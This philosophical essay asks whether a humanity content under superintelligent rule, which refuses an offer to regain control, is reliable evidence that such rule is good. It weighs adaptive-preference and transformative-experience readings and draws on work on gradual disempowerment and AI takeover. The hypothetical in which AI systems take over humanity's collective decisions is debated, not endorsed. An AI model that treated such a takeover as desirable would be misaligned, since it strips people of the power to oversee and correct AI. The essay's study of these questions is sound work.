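# Adaptive preferences, transformative experience and what a humanity served by superintelligence would want

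## A humanity cared for by superintelligence, and two ways to read its contentment

An adaptive preference is, roughly, a liking that someone forms because they have few options. A transformative experience teaches a person something no description could have taught them and changes what they care about. Philosophers developed both ideas to think about individual lives, such as those of women who put up with violent husbands or couples deciding whether to have a child. The ideas also apply to a distant future in which superintelligent systems, meaning machines far better than any human at almost every kind of thinking, might run the world so well and for so long that people no longer wished to run it themselves. If those people were content, how strong would their contentment be as evidence that the arrangement was good?

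### The served humanity

Suppose that superintelligent systems took over humankind's large collective decisions about a hundred and fifty years ago and have made them well. They decide how much land goes back to forest, which dangerous technologies stay unbuilt, how fast people spread to other planets and what kinds of new minds come into existence. Nobody alive remembers humans making these decisions. Disease is rare and poverty is gone. In private life people do as they like. They choose their partners, their religion, the town they live in, and their work if they want any. Nobody drugs people or lies to them. Schools teach the history of self-government, including its defenders' best arguments, and anyone who asks the systems why they did something gets a true answer.

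Then, for the first time, the systems offer to return the major decisions to human assemblies, with or without the systems as advisers. They will punish nobody for accepting. People discuss the offer for some years, then a large majority turns it down, cheerfully saying, "We do not want control."

This population, which we can call a *served humanity*, lacks *authorship*, meaning that humanity decides the course of its own future rather than receiving a good future from others. Authorship is different from personal freedom, which these people have in plenty. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two losses. "Incapacitation" is the loss of people's power to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful pursuits. "Disenfranchisement" is the loss of human influence over the shape of civilisation. A served humanity is completely disenfranchised but not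 at all incapacitated. Authorship requires somewhat more than avoiding disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, since he would count a single human dictator's whims as human influence, even though the dictator's subjects decide very little.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. At the scale of the species, it describes control as a collective capacity "to set and reset goals" that determine which future humanity inhabits. People served by superintelligence get excellent results but lack control in this sense, because they do not set the goals. Humanity's authorship of its future is already partial and untidy, since, as Chin and colleagues point out, it has no central authority and its goals emerge from billions of people acting through markets, institutions and the spread of ideas.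 Some writers doubt that humanity ever had control to lose.

One could object that a population that turns down a real offer has made a very large decision about its future, so perhaps it has authorship after all. The objection has some force, because a people who could take the decisions back on any day they liked would keep the power to reset their goals, even if they never used it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its account of permanent disempowerment excludes dependence and temporary delegation, and counts only a loss of influence that is both extensive and permanent. But a single vote to leave everything to others gives people little authorship. Afterwards they settle none of the questions about forests, planets or new minds, and if the offer lapses they cannot change their answer. The case is most troubling if the refusal is final, so it is best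 to imagine it that way.

Iain M. Banks's well-known Culture novels describe a similar society, in which people live in perfect health for around four hundred years while machines called Minds run the great ships and population centres. In the essay *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, complains that the Minds have taken over the role of main character. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom with no such beings above them. He treats their preference as highly informative, though not conclusive, because we have only existing preferences from which to construct the future. One commenter defended the Minds as useful, arguing that people need something like them for protection from other people who would seize power. A separate difficulty is that Yudkowsky's readers have never lived in the Culture. A served humanity, facing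 much the same question from the inside, prefers to keep the superintelligence.

### Losing control by small steps

Humanity could reach this point without any machine rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route on which every step looks sensible to whoever takes it. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, which it attributes to two causes. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, so firms depend on people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse, and ideas need people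 to hold them.

As AI reduces institutions' need for people, people lose influence over them. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, then how to draft them, and eventually what the existing law is. Fixing one problem can create another elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and shares them out, citizens have an income, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such citizens to people in states funded by oil revenue, where rulers have less reason to listen to the public.

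In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. A served humanity is an idealized version of that outcome. The same researchers expect systems that no longer need people to drift away from what people want, in the worst case until even necessities are out of reach. The served case assumes instead that people lose influence but the systems keep providing what they want. This assumption separates the question about contentment from one about neglect, and is not a forecast that such good care is likely.

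Two features of the slide matter for the argument about contentment. First, nobody chose the served life as a whole; it came about through many small delegations, each made for a local reason. Second, people's tastes changed along the way. Kulveit and colleagues remark that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and that many past societies would have found the modern Western view of individual freedom as a central source of meaning wrong or incomprehensible. The served people's indifference to control therefore has a history, as does a present-day reader's attachment to it.

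### What people say, how they fare and what reflection would endorse

The question of whether the served life is good combines three questions: what served people would say about their lives, whether those lives would in fact go well for them, and what *idealized reflection* would endorse. Idealized reflection means what people would conclude under better conditions of thought, such as more information, more time and no manipulation.

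What people say about their lives, how well those lives are going, and what they would endorse on reflection can all differ. People may speak well of lives that are going badly, as some victims of long mistreatment do, or complain about lives that are going very well. They might also have good lives in a future they would reject on reflection. Kulveit and colleagues write that losing control over the economy's direction would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level. Someone who agrees with them thinks that a future can be comfortable for everyone and still be one that humanity should not want. Someone else might hold that people's ability to direct their own future matters only because it has usually kept them safe and fed. That person would have no further objection once welfare was secure.

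Idealized reflection is the least familiar and most contested of these notions. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a popular view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He doubts that this is an authoritative standard, partly because the idealized version may be indeterminate. The worry is especially clear for a humanity served by superintelligence, because reflection has to start with particular people. Present-day people and served people might both think longer and better and still disagree. For now it is enough that reflection can find fault with a first opinion, which nearly everyone accepts.

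The dispute is about how far the words of those served are evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. The welfare of those served is relevant only because people would take it into account when reflecting.

### The two readings

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that he does not want them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox to illustrate adaptive preference, which he saw as an unconscious way to escape the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. Other philosophers put more weight on lifelong habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, one of several poor working women in India who thought a husband's violence was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo's definition has fewer conditions. She defines an adaptive preference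 as a preference for an option, formed in response to a limited set of options that includes it. The process need not be unconscious, the option need not be bad, and the person need not be worse off for liking it. Someone who loves the only music ever played in her valley has an adaptive preference in this sense, and it may do her no harm. This definition suits the case of a humanity served by superintelligence because it leaves open whether people's contentment is a misfortune.

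The idea of transformative experience comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, such an experience changes a person epistemically, by teaching them what it is like when nothing else could, and personally, by changing their core preferences and life goals. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably does only the first, while having a first child, Paul's central example, is supposed to do both. The change can also be gradual. No single coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms anyone, but after some decades two people may share a life that neither could have imagined at the start. Some philosophers reply that imagination, or acquaintance with similar experiences, can reveal a good deal in advance, so it is not certain that any given change, including the move to a life served by superintelligence, meets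 the strict definition.

Each idea yields a reading of the refusal. On the *adaptation reading*, the served people's contentment is an adaptive preference, so we should discount it. They came to like the machines' rule while it was the only arrangement they had, and their tastes had set before the offer came. On the *transformation reading*, we should trust their contentment because it rests on what they have learned by living the served life. They know from daily experience what it is like to have others decide well for them, and a reader who recoils from the prospect lacks that experience.

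Neither reading fits perfectly. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave them up, whereas people in the sixth generation never wanted control, so their case is closer to lifelong habit than to the fable. The transformation reading has trouble with people born into the served life, because the change in concerns happened across generations and not within their own lives. The new knowledge also may not explain the change in values. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* describes the knowledge as causing the new priorities, while the Stanford entry allows that the two may merely arrive together. In that case, served people could know exactly what their life is like and still be indifferent to control for some other reason.

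If people served by superintelligence say "we do not want control", their words fit both readings equally well. They may never have had control and have shaped their hopes to suit, or they may have discovered that deciding the fate of the species adds little to a life except worry. They would be sincere in either case. Their education does not help much to settle the question, even though they know the arguments for self-government. A defender of the adaptation reading will say that they weigh those arguments with adapted tastes, and a defender of the transformation reading will say that arguments were never a substitute for living the life. Both processes may even be at work in the same person, just as someone who grows up on an island with no boats may love it because there is nowhere else to go and also know things about island life that no visitor could.

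The two readings disagree about how likely served people would be to decline control if idealized reflection would reject the served life. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks reflection is equally likely to endorse that life or reject it, and that served people would decline control with probability 0.95 if reflection would endorse it. If adaptation is strong, they might still decline with probability 0.90 if reflection would reject it. Their refusal then raises the observer's confidence that reflection would endorse the served life only from 0.50 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. If living the life tends to show people what is wrong with it, they might decline with probability only 0.30 if reflection would reject it, and the same refusal raises the observer's confidence to about 0.76.

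We can discount the refusal as adaptation, or trust it as the judgement of people who have lived the life. A third position, which draws on Terlazzo's work, is that each reading holds at a different time, one before the change and the other after it. The fourth is that reflection gives no single verdict, so the refusal cannot be evidence of one. These positions differ on whether the origin of a preference decides its authority, who can compare the two lives, and whether the wish to decide really fades when others decide well.

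## The case for discounting a served humanity's contentment as adaptation

The best argument for the adaptation reading does not require any fault in the served people. It starts from a question about utilitarianism, roughly the view that the best arrangement is the one that satisfies people's wants most fully. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), Elster asked why people's wants should settle whether an arrangement is good if the arrangement has already shaped those wants. Suppose someone fences off the vines and the fox thinks the grapes are sour. By a utilitarian reckoning, the fence does him no harm. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he will never have any, so it would be odd to defend the fence by citing his opinion of them.

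A served humanity's vote has the same weakness, because the voters formed their opinion of control under the machines' rule. If their ancestors had kept human assemblies, a different population might have voted just as cheerfully to keep them. If people approve of whatever arrangement they grow up under, we can't use their approval to decide which arrangement to prefer. The argument assumes that people come to like whatever they have, more or less regardless of its merits. It doesn't require malice or deception, and it would apply even to served people who were cleverer and more honest than we are. Philosophers have described several ways people might come to like what they have.

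### How the fox stops wanting the grapes

In Elster's account, the fox feels an unpleasant tension, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, because he wants grapes that he cannot reach. His mind relieves the tension by lowering his opinion of the grapes, and he does not notice the change. Elster calls this a "blind psychic process operating 'behind the back' of the person", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives on autonomy. The fox is as hungry as before but no longer frustrated. Elster relies on the fox's unawareness to distinguish adaptation from learning.

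The fox in the fable also makes a factual mistake, since the grapes are ripe. He could have lost his appetite for them and still believed they were ripe. A served person who believes that governing was always a waste of time may be making the same kind of mistake, which a good history lesson would correct. Another may agree that governing can be absorbing and important but not want to do it. The served people's schools teach the history of self-government fairly, so any adaptation that survives is probably of this second kind, a change in taste that involves no false belief.

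Elster contrasts the fox with people who shape their own desires on purpose, which he calls character planning. The opening of his chapter includes the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, gives an everyday example from her own dieting. She has trained herself to walk past the bread and the cheese, and she no longer craves them. Elster thinks character planning is better than the fox's self-deception because the planner acts as a rational and autonomous agent. Baber, however, values autonomy only as a means of getting people what they prefer, and she thinks fooling oneself may be the better method because it takes less work.

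The generation that first handed the large decisions to machines could have planned its character in Elster's sense. Having judged that the machines governed better, its members might have tried to lose the wish to govern, much as a retired surgeon tries to stop caring how the hospital runs. Their great-grandchildren got the same indifference from their upbringing. They did not choose it, even though an ancestor did.

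There is also a test for sour grapes. As Baber explains, Elster regards the fox's desire as unstable, because the fox loses it when he thinks the grapes are out of reach and regains it when he finds that he can have them. In her version of the story, he then jumps. Served people had a similar chance and did not take it. A few years of discussion may be too short a time to undo the habits of six generations, but that explanation appeals to habit, which can work without any frustrated desire.

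### Contentment in bad conditions

The writers who applied Elster's idea to poverty mainly emphasize habit. The economist Amartya Sen objected to using people's satisfaction to measure how well they are doing, because someone who has been poor all her life learns to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so her answers about her satisfaction understate what she lacks. The best-known examples of this are in Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development* (2000).

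Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. She knew that things were like this and would stay so, and she neither protested nor wasted energy on getting upset. Nussbaum thinks that Jayamma lacked "the sense that what was happening to her was a wrong". Yet Jayamma was not submissive in general, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity. People can adapt to one deprivation and resist another, so even if people served by superintelligence are independent in private life, their indifference to collective control may still be an adaptation.

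Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to keep flies off their food and to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together that they were cleaner now.

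These women were content in conditions that almost anyone would call bad. A defender of the adaptation reading needs such cases, because they make it plausible that served people would be content even if idealized reflection would lead them to reject their lives. But the women stopped being content after the programme. Served people have already had the equivalent, an honest education and a public debate, and they are still content. Perhaps they have adapted more deeply than the women had, or perhaps they have nothing comparable to complain about.

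The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences partly by their bad results. Roughly, she counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and the person would probably give it up under better conditions. She objects to what people with such preferences end up with, and does not think they lack autonomy.

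Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, is more willing to find fault with the desire itself. A deformed desire is one by which the oppressed "come to desire that which is oppressive to them", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Ann Cudd. Philosophers have often tried to screen out bad desires by asking what a person would want if she had full information and no mental disorder. Superson argues that deformed desires pass this test, since a woman could know everything relevant about her marriage and still want to serve. Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant, under which such desires are irrational for anyone who appreciates that her worth equals other people's.

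Superson's argument is also a problem for idealized reflection. If reflection requires only better conditions for thinking, served people might reflect as well as anyone could and still have a deformed desire at the end. Someone who accepts her argument has to require more of good reflection, such as that people have a proper sense of their own standing.

### The definitions applied to served people

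Served people lack only control; they are not poor or abused. The table lists the conditions in each definition and includes Terlazzo's broad definition for comparison.

| Account | Condition | Does a served humanity meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | The person first wanted the option | Fails for everyone born into the served life; unclear for the founders |
| Elster | The option was out of reach | Met until the systems made their offer |
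| Elster | An unconscious process relieved frustration by lowering the option's value | Unclear for the founders; fails for their descendants, who had no frustration to relieve |
| Elster | The desire revives when the option becomes available | Fails, since they refuse the offer |
| Sen and Nussbaum | Lifelong habit shaped the preference | Met |
| Sen and Nussbaum | People report satisfaction while visibly going short | Fails for health, food and safety; unclear for control |
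| Nussbaum | The person does not know that she could object | Fails, since schools teach the case for self-government |
| Khader | The preference is at odds with basic flourishing | Unclear: it depends on whether flourishing includes authorship |
| Khader | The preference formed in conditions bad for flourishing | Unclear for the same reason |
| Khader | The person would probably change her mind in better conditions | Unclear, since nobody alive has lived under human control |
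| Superson | The desire survives full information | Met, as far as information can come from teaching |
| Superson | Nobody who appreciated her equal worth would adopt the desire | Unclear |
| Terlazzo | The preference formed in response to a limited set of options that includes the preferred one | Met |

Served people clearly meet the conditions about how a preference formed, except for Elster's, which describe a disappointment that most served people never had. For most of the conditions about harm, it is unclear whether served people meet them.

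Superson's condition about equal worth might apply to people in perfect comfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. Unlike her, served people have plenty of interests, and the systems give those interests full weight. They defer to the systems' judgement, as a passenger defers to a pilot, without thinking that the systems matter more than they do.

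On the largest questions, however, the likeness is closer. A served humanity has largely stopped forming views about how far to spread through space or what kinds of mind to create, so the systems have few views to weigh. This might matter even if the systems are considerate, because even a considerate husband cannot take account of ambitions that the wife in Hill's example never develops. But having no ambitions for one's species is a much less obvious sign of too little self-respect than having none for oneself.

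Served people also have no oppressor. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021), which discusses why women are sometimes complicit in their own subordination, points out that accounts of adaptive preference usually assume people will move towards flourishing unless something interferes. The article argues that interference does not explain every case and defends an alternative account that draws on phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. If it is right, the absence of coercion in the served world does not show that people's acquiescence is unobjectionable, but "adaptation" would also be the wrong name for what had happened to them.

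### Whether adapted people are irrational or unfree

Several philosophers have defended the women in these examples against the charge that something is wrong with their minds. Baber thinks Jayamma judged the odds well. Jayamma looked at how life went for women in her position, concluded that she would not get a better job, and spared herself the anger. She would have preferred a better job, but if she had to keep her existing one, she preferred to do it without outrage. Since no better job was available, she was doing as well as she could. Baber adds that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what rights she believed she had.

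Baber treats a preference as a disposition to choose, given enough information, which someone can have without feeling any longing. By this standard the women in Andhra Pradesh preferred clean water all along and needed only to learn that they could get it. Baber's dieter no longer craves cheese but would eat it at once if it stopped making her fat. Because a preference can remain unsatisfied after the craving has gone, Baber's account also explains why improving someone's life is better than teaching her to put up with it.

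This defence of Jayamma does not extend to served people in the same way, which is awkward for the adaptation reading. Jayamma's acceptance of her job was little evidence of what she preferred, because she would have readily taken a better one. Served people turned down control when they could have had it, and they knew the arguments on both sides, so on Baber's account they do seem to prefer the served life. Discounting their preference requires claiming that adaptation changed what they are disposed to choose as well as what they crave. Baber allows that this sometimes happens but thinks it rarer than many writers suggest, and her reading of Jayamma removes one of the standard examples of it.

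Other philosophers accept that people's preferences can adapt but deny that people thereby lose their autonomy. Marilyn Friedman holds that a woman might reflect critically, consider her other options and still choose to stay with an abusive partner. Andrea Westlund holds that people can be freely committed to norms that subordinate them, as long as they are prepared to answer to others for the commitment. Served people, who have debated the offer for years, easily pass both tests. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. A served person who could list the drawbacks of losing control and still think the arrangement worthwhile would be more like these women than like the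 fox.

Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, surveyed the public on this dispute, using a story in which a woman endures domestic violence and varying the culture in which it was set. They asked about her attitudes, what she ought to do and who was to blame. Respondents often thought she had adapted to her situation, but they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. They also showed some tendency to blame her for the abuse. Answers varied with respondents' gender and political orientation, but not with the story's cultural setting.

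People, then, do not ordinarily seem to treat "adapted" and "free" as opposites, which is a reason not to rest the adaptation reading on the claim that served people are confused or unfree. The survey gives much less support to believing what adapted people tell us about their circumstances. We can think a woman is rational to stay in a marriage, given what she would lose by leaving, without taking her acceptance as a sign that the marriage is good. The tendency to blame the victim is also a reason to be wary of treating public opinion about such cases as expert opinion.

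### Whether authorship belongs to flourishing

Defenders of the adaptation reading often claim that served people have lost something and adapted to the loss, which is a stronger claim than that their contentment is weak evidence. On Khader's definition, a preference is adaptive only if it is at odds with the person's flourishing. Served people have everything else that flourishing requires, so their preference meets this condition only if authorship is also part of flourishing. The two sides disagree about whether it is, for people who are safe, healthy and free in private life. Defenders therefore cannot show that authorship matters by arguing that the preference is adaptive in Khader's sense, because that argument already assumes that authorship is part of flourishing.

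This problem doesn't arise with Jayamma, because we can establish that low pay for heavy work is bad for her without settling any dispute about her attitude to it. A doctor could likewise measure the malnutrition in Andhra Pradesh, but in the served world every such measurement shows people doing well.

One solution is to argue for authorship separately. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, the things a just society should enable each citizen to do and be, includes effective participation in political choices. She argues for the list on independent grounds, so she can decide what belongs on it without first calling anyone's preferences adaptive. She wants citizens to be able to do these things but leaves them free not to. A standing offer of control would arguably give served people the capability to participate politically even if they never used it, but a final refusal of that offer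 would take it away.

But Nussbaum gives people's desires a limited role in supporting her list. She rejects both the view that all existing preferences count equally and the opposite view, which she calls platonism, that preferences are irrelevant to what is good. Her main argument for the list does not depend on desire, but she thinks it important that the list largely agrees with what informed people want. She likewise counts it in the programme's favour that the women of Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not go back. Served people are also informed and would not go back, but they do not want political control. On this one item, her argument and people's desires no longer agree, at least among the served. Nussbaum could fairly reply that tradition can shape even people's preference for basic liberties, which is why she thinks a democracy should not simply defer to entrenched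 desires. But her case for political control would then rest almost entirely on the argument that does not depend on desire.

Superson's appeal to equal worth offers another way to identify adaptation, because people could fail to respect themselves without being any worse off in comfort or health. But the argument is still circular, because to know whether served people undervalue themselves, we would have to know whether self-respect requires a people to govern itself when others would do it better.

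### The kindly master

The republican tradition in political philosophy offers a more promising reply. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life as he pleases, whether or not he ever does. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, even if he is fond of the master, because he lives well only for as long as the master chooses to let him.

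The superintelligent systems look a lot like kindly masters. They treat people well and tell them the truth, but once the offer to return control has lapsed, nobody could make them keep doing so. We can establish this from how power is arranged, without knowing whether authorship is part of flourishing or whether anyone minds its absence. To that extent, Pettit's idea avoids the circularity. It also explains why served people's cheerfulness might seem irrelevant, since a slave's affection for his master does not free him.

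The difficulty returns when we ask why domination is bad if the master never interferes. Pettit points to its effects on the people dominated. They cannot be sure of the master's mood tomorrow, so they watch their words and flatter him, and everyone knows that they are his inferiors. Served people, however, have been treated consistently for a century and a half. They do not flatter the systems, because it would gain them nothing, and they sleep soundly. But they still have the status of people who live by another's permission. Many readers will feel that this is bad in itself, and they may be right. A served person who does not mind it disagrees with those readers about much the same thing as before, the value of being in charge.

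Whether served people are dominated also depends on what makes a power arbitrary. In *Republicanism* Pettit counts a power as non-arbitrary if something forces its holder to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. If engineers had built the systems so that they had to do this, the systems might not be masters at all. In later work he puts more weight on whether the people affected control the power themselves. By that standard served people are plainly dominated, but only because it already requires the control they say they can do without.

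Pettit therefore gives an opponent of the served life a precise complaint, which has strong practical force if there is any chance that the systems will change. But the complaint is not a reason to think that the people's contentment is an adaptation, and the slave's report that he is happy may be accurate.

### Whether adaptation explains anything

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the familiar examples of adaptive preference are problematic, the reason cannot be that they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

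Comparing cases makes the claim plausible. A dancer injures her knee, gives up the stage and comes to love teaching more than she ever loved performing. Her preference adapted to her options, and nobody thinks that makes it suspect. Elizabeth Barnes has raised related doubts about dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptation. A woman with many good offers, by contrast, might take Jayamma's job on a whim and accept the same unfair pay. Her preference would not be an adaptation to anything, yet it would seem at least as unfortunate as Jayamma's. This suggests that the unfair pay, not the adaptation, is what bothers us about Jayamma's case.

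The same reasoning applies to served people. On this argument, whether they are worse off without authorship depends on its value, not on how they became indifferent to it. If authorship is worth having, they are missing something valuable, and would be even if they had become indifferent by accident. If it is not, their adaptation has done them no harm.

The best answer is to separate what makes a preference bad from what makes it poor evidence. A thermometer stuck at twenty degrees doesn't change the temperature of the room, and its reading may be correct, but it is uninformative because it would read twenty at any temperature. Similarly, adaptation might not make served people's lives any worse, but their approval would still be uninformative if they would have approved just as warmly of a worse life. Dorsey asks what is wrong with certain preferences. Whether a served humanity's contentment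 is good evidence is a different question, and the history of the preference matters to it. This answer also avoids the circle, because we can doubt that people's approval is good evidence without first knowing whether their lives are good.

How much to discount contentment then depends on how hard the adaptation is to reverse. People do not adapt to everything. Vasanti, who once accepted her husband's violence as part of being a woman, eventually left him and went on to help other battered women report their cases to the police. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds once they learned that things could be different. If adaptation usually reverses when people have information and a way out, then contentment that outlasts both deserves some weight. Served people's contentment has outlasted a good education and a real offer of a way out. But it has not yet been tested by any experience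 of being in control, whereas the women in Andhra Pradesh who now have clean water could compare it with what they had before.

Present-day people came to value humanity's control over its future when no other intelligence could take over. On Terlazzo's definition their preference is adaptive too, and their distaste for the served life may be no better as evidence than the served people's liking for it. Someone who discounts the served people's contentment on these grounds must also discount her own distaste, unless she can show that she would have noticed if human control were a bad thing.

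## The case for trusting people who have lived the served life

On the transformation reading, a present-day reader who dislikes the idea of the served life is limited more by her inexperience than by the history of her tastes. She can picture the good hospitals and the empty parliament, but if L. A. Paul is right about how much only experience can teach, she can't imagine what it would be like to live there as someone who belonged.

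### The vampire's friends

Paul's best-known example comes from *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). A woman has one chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and the change is permanent. She would gain enormous strength and new senses but would have to drink blood and stay out of the sun. Her friends, who used to live and think much as she does, have all become vampires and love it. They tell her that their lives have a purpose they lacked before and that they would not go back if they could. They drink only the blood of cows and chickens, so she would not have to kill people. When she asks what it is like, they say she would have to be a vampire to know.

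Paul contrasts this with a standard picture of rational choice. For each option, a person gives every possible outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. She can do this only if she has a value for every outcome.

Sometimes she has no value to put in. In a talk on the same subject, Paul imagines choosing breakfast in Thailand between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tasted. Some people call durian ambrosia, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer. Neither description tells her how durian will taste to her, so she can't say whether she would prefer it to pineapple. Paul compares this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has grown up in a black-and-white room and has read everything about colour, but she still learns something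 when she first sees a red fire engine.

A wrong guess about durian spoils one breakfast, but the vampire's bite is permanent and also changes the person who will judge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman would value a vampire's life at −50 today and at +80 once she was a vampire. Even with a perfect description of that life, she would not know which number to use. Paul concludes that she cannot decide rationally by asking what her life would be like. She could still decide on moral grounds, or by finding out how people in general respond to the change, but Paul thinks a decision made only in those ways would leave out what she most wants to know.

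Several philosophers reject this conclusion about rationality. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, argues that the cases Paul describes raise no difficulty for standard approaches. Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, reports a common reply that people choose by their present preferences and that a transformative decision is just one made under great uncertainty. The transformation reading does not depend on who is right about rationality, because it relies only on Paul's claims about knowledge, which imply that outsiders' judgements of a life are partly guesswork.

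Paul calls it "awfully suspect" for the woman to rely on the vampires' testimony alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. So her argument casts doubt on the outsider's distaste without showing that the insiders are right. A defender of the transformation reading has to add that the vampires are well placed to say whether being a vampire is good for vampires, though they may be poor advisers on whether a human should join them. Much of the question about a served humanity is likewise about how good the arrangement is for the people who live under it.

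### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they will become. A woman can rationally accept or refuse the bite, depending on whether she wants to find out. The discovery has value whether or not the new life turns out to be pleasant.

Few philosophers have accepted this proposal, according to Villiger. If the unknown quality of a vampire's life could outweigh every consideration the woman knows about, it could presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. The proposal also gives no guidance to someone whose options are all transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that curiosity seems a poor reason for having a child, since it shows no concern for the child.

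The last two complaints are more serious for a whole civilisation. Once superintelligent systems exist, people who keep governing themselves alongside them will also be living in a new way, so a wish for discovery favours neither course. The generation that hands over control will see only the beginning of the change, and its descendants, who had no say, will become the new kind of people. Choosing for the sake of discovery also fits badly with the served people's own vote. They have never governed themselves, so curiosity would have been a reason to accept the offer, and either they were not curious or they thought something else mattered more.

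### A change that nobody chose

The woman in Paul's example makes one decision about herself on one day, whereas a humanity that gradually came to be served never made such a decision. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who wrote about life-changing decisions before Paul did, offers more suitable terms. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) suggests that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions but not for very small or very large ones, much as Newtonian physics does for objects. A post from Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates her view of small decisions with a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes, who has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one.

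Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three kinds of big change: opting, converting and drifting. Someone who opts makes an irreversible decision that will change what she cares about most. She knows this at the time, and afterwards she remains aware of the life she turned down. Accepting the vampire's bite is an example of opting. A convert undergoes a sharp change of outlook, as some people did when they joined or left the communist movement. Someone who drifts arrives at a new life through a series of decisions, each of which seemed small at the time.

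If humanity lost control through the many small delegations that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it drifted. Ullmann-Margalit's earlier essay *Opting* treats big decisions as private. But drifting may be even more typical of societies than of individuals, because a society has no single mind that could recognise a decision as big.

Drifting into the served life raises more doubt about whether people consented to it than about whether they know what it is like. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, whose work Villiger surveys, argue that people undergo many, perhaps most, transformative experiences without choosing them as such. A woman who saves a child from an oncoming car may be disabled for life, and another woman may develop a genetic disease. Neither agreed to the change, but both know what their new lives are like. The people who delegated decisions to machines resemble the rescuer, since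 they chose each action without considering how it would transform them. Their descendants are more like the woman with the disease.

A gradual change might even give us better witnesses than a sudden one. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it reasonable to approach a big decision in small steps, as a couple might live together before marrying, because the change is then less abrupt and easier to reverse. If people at each stage of the handover remembered the stage before and preferred the new one, their approval would be based on experience of both.

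But we can't add these approvals together to get an approval of the whole change. People in each decade compare it with the one before by their own current tastes, so every comparison could favour the later decade even if the people who began the process would have been appalled by the result. Their reaction wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, since many Europeans of 1500 would have been appalled by modern religious toleration, which also spread in stages.

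People born after the handover are in a different position again, like children born to vampires. Such a child would know what a vampire's life is like as well as anyone does, but she could not say, as her parents could, that she would never go back, because she was never human.

### What ants can report

People today may not know how the served life feels or what options a superintelligent system would have. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that such a system would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that human concepts describe poorly. Because no human can give an example of such an option, Conitzer writes short memoirs by imaginary people whose purpose is to do what ants would want.

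In one memoir, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms, release them beside the ants' colonies and spear them. The ants cannot understand this even after it has happened. In another, people have given up on asking the ants about such matters and set up a council to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. On the council's advice, engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster.

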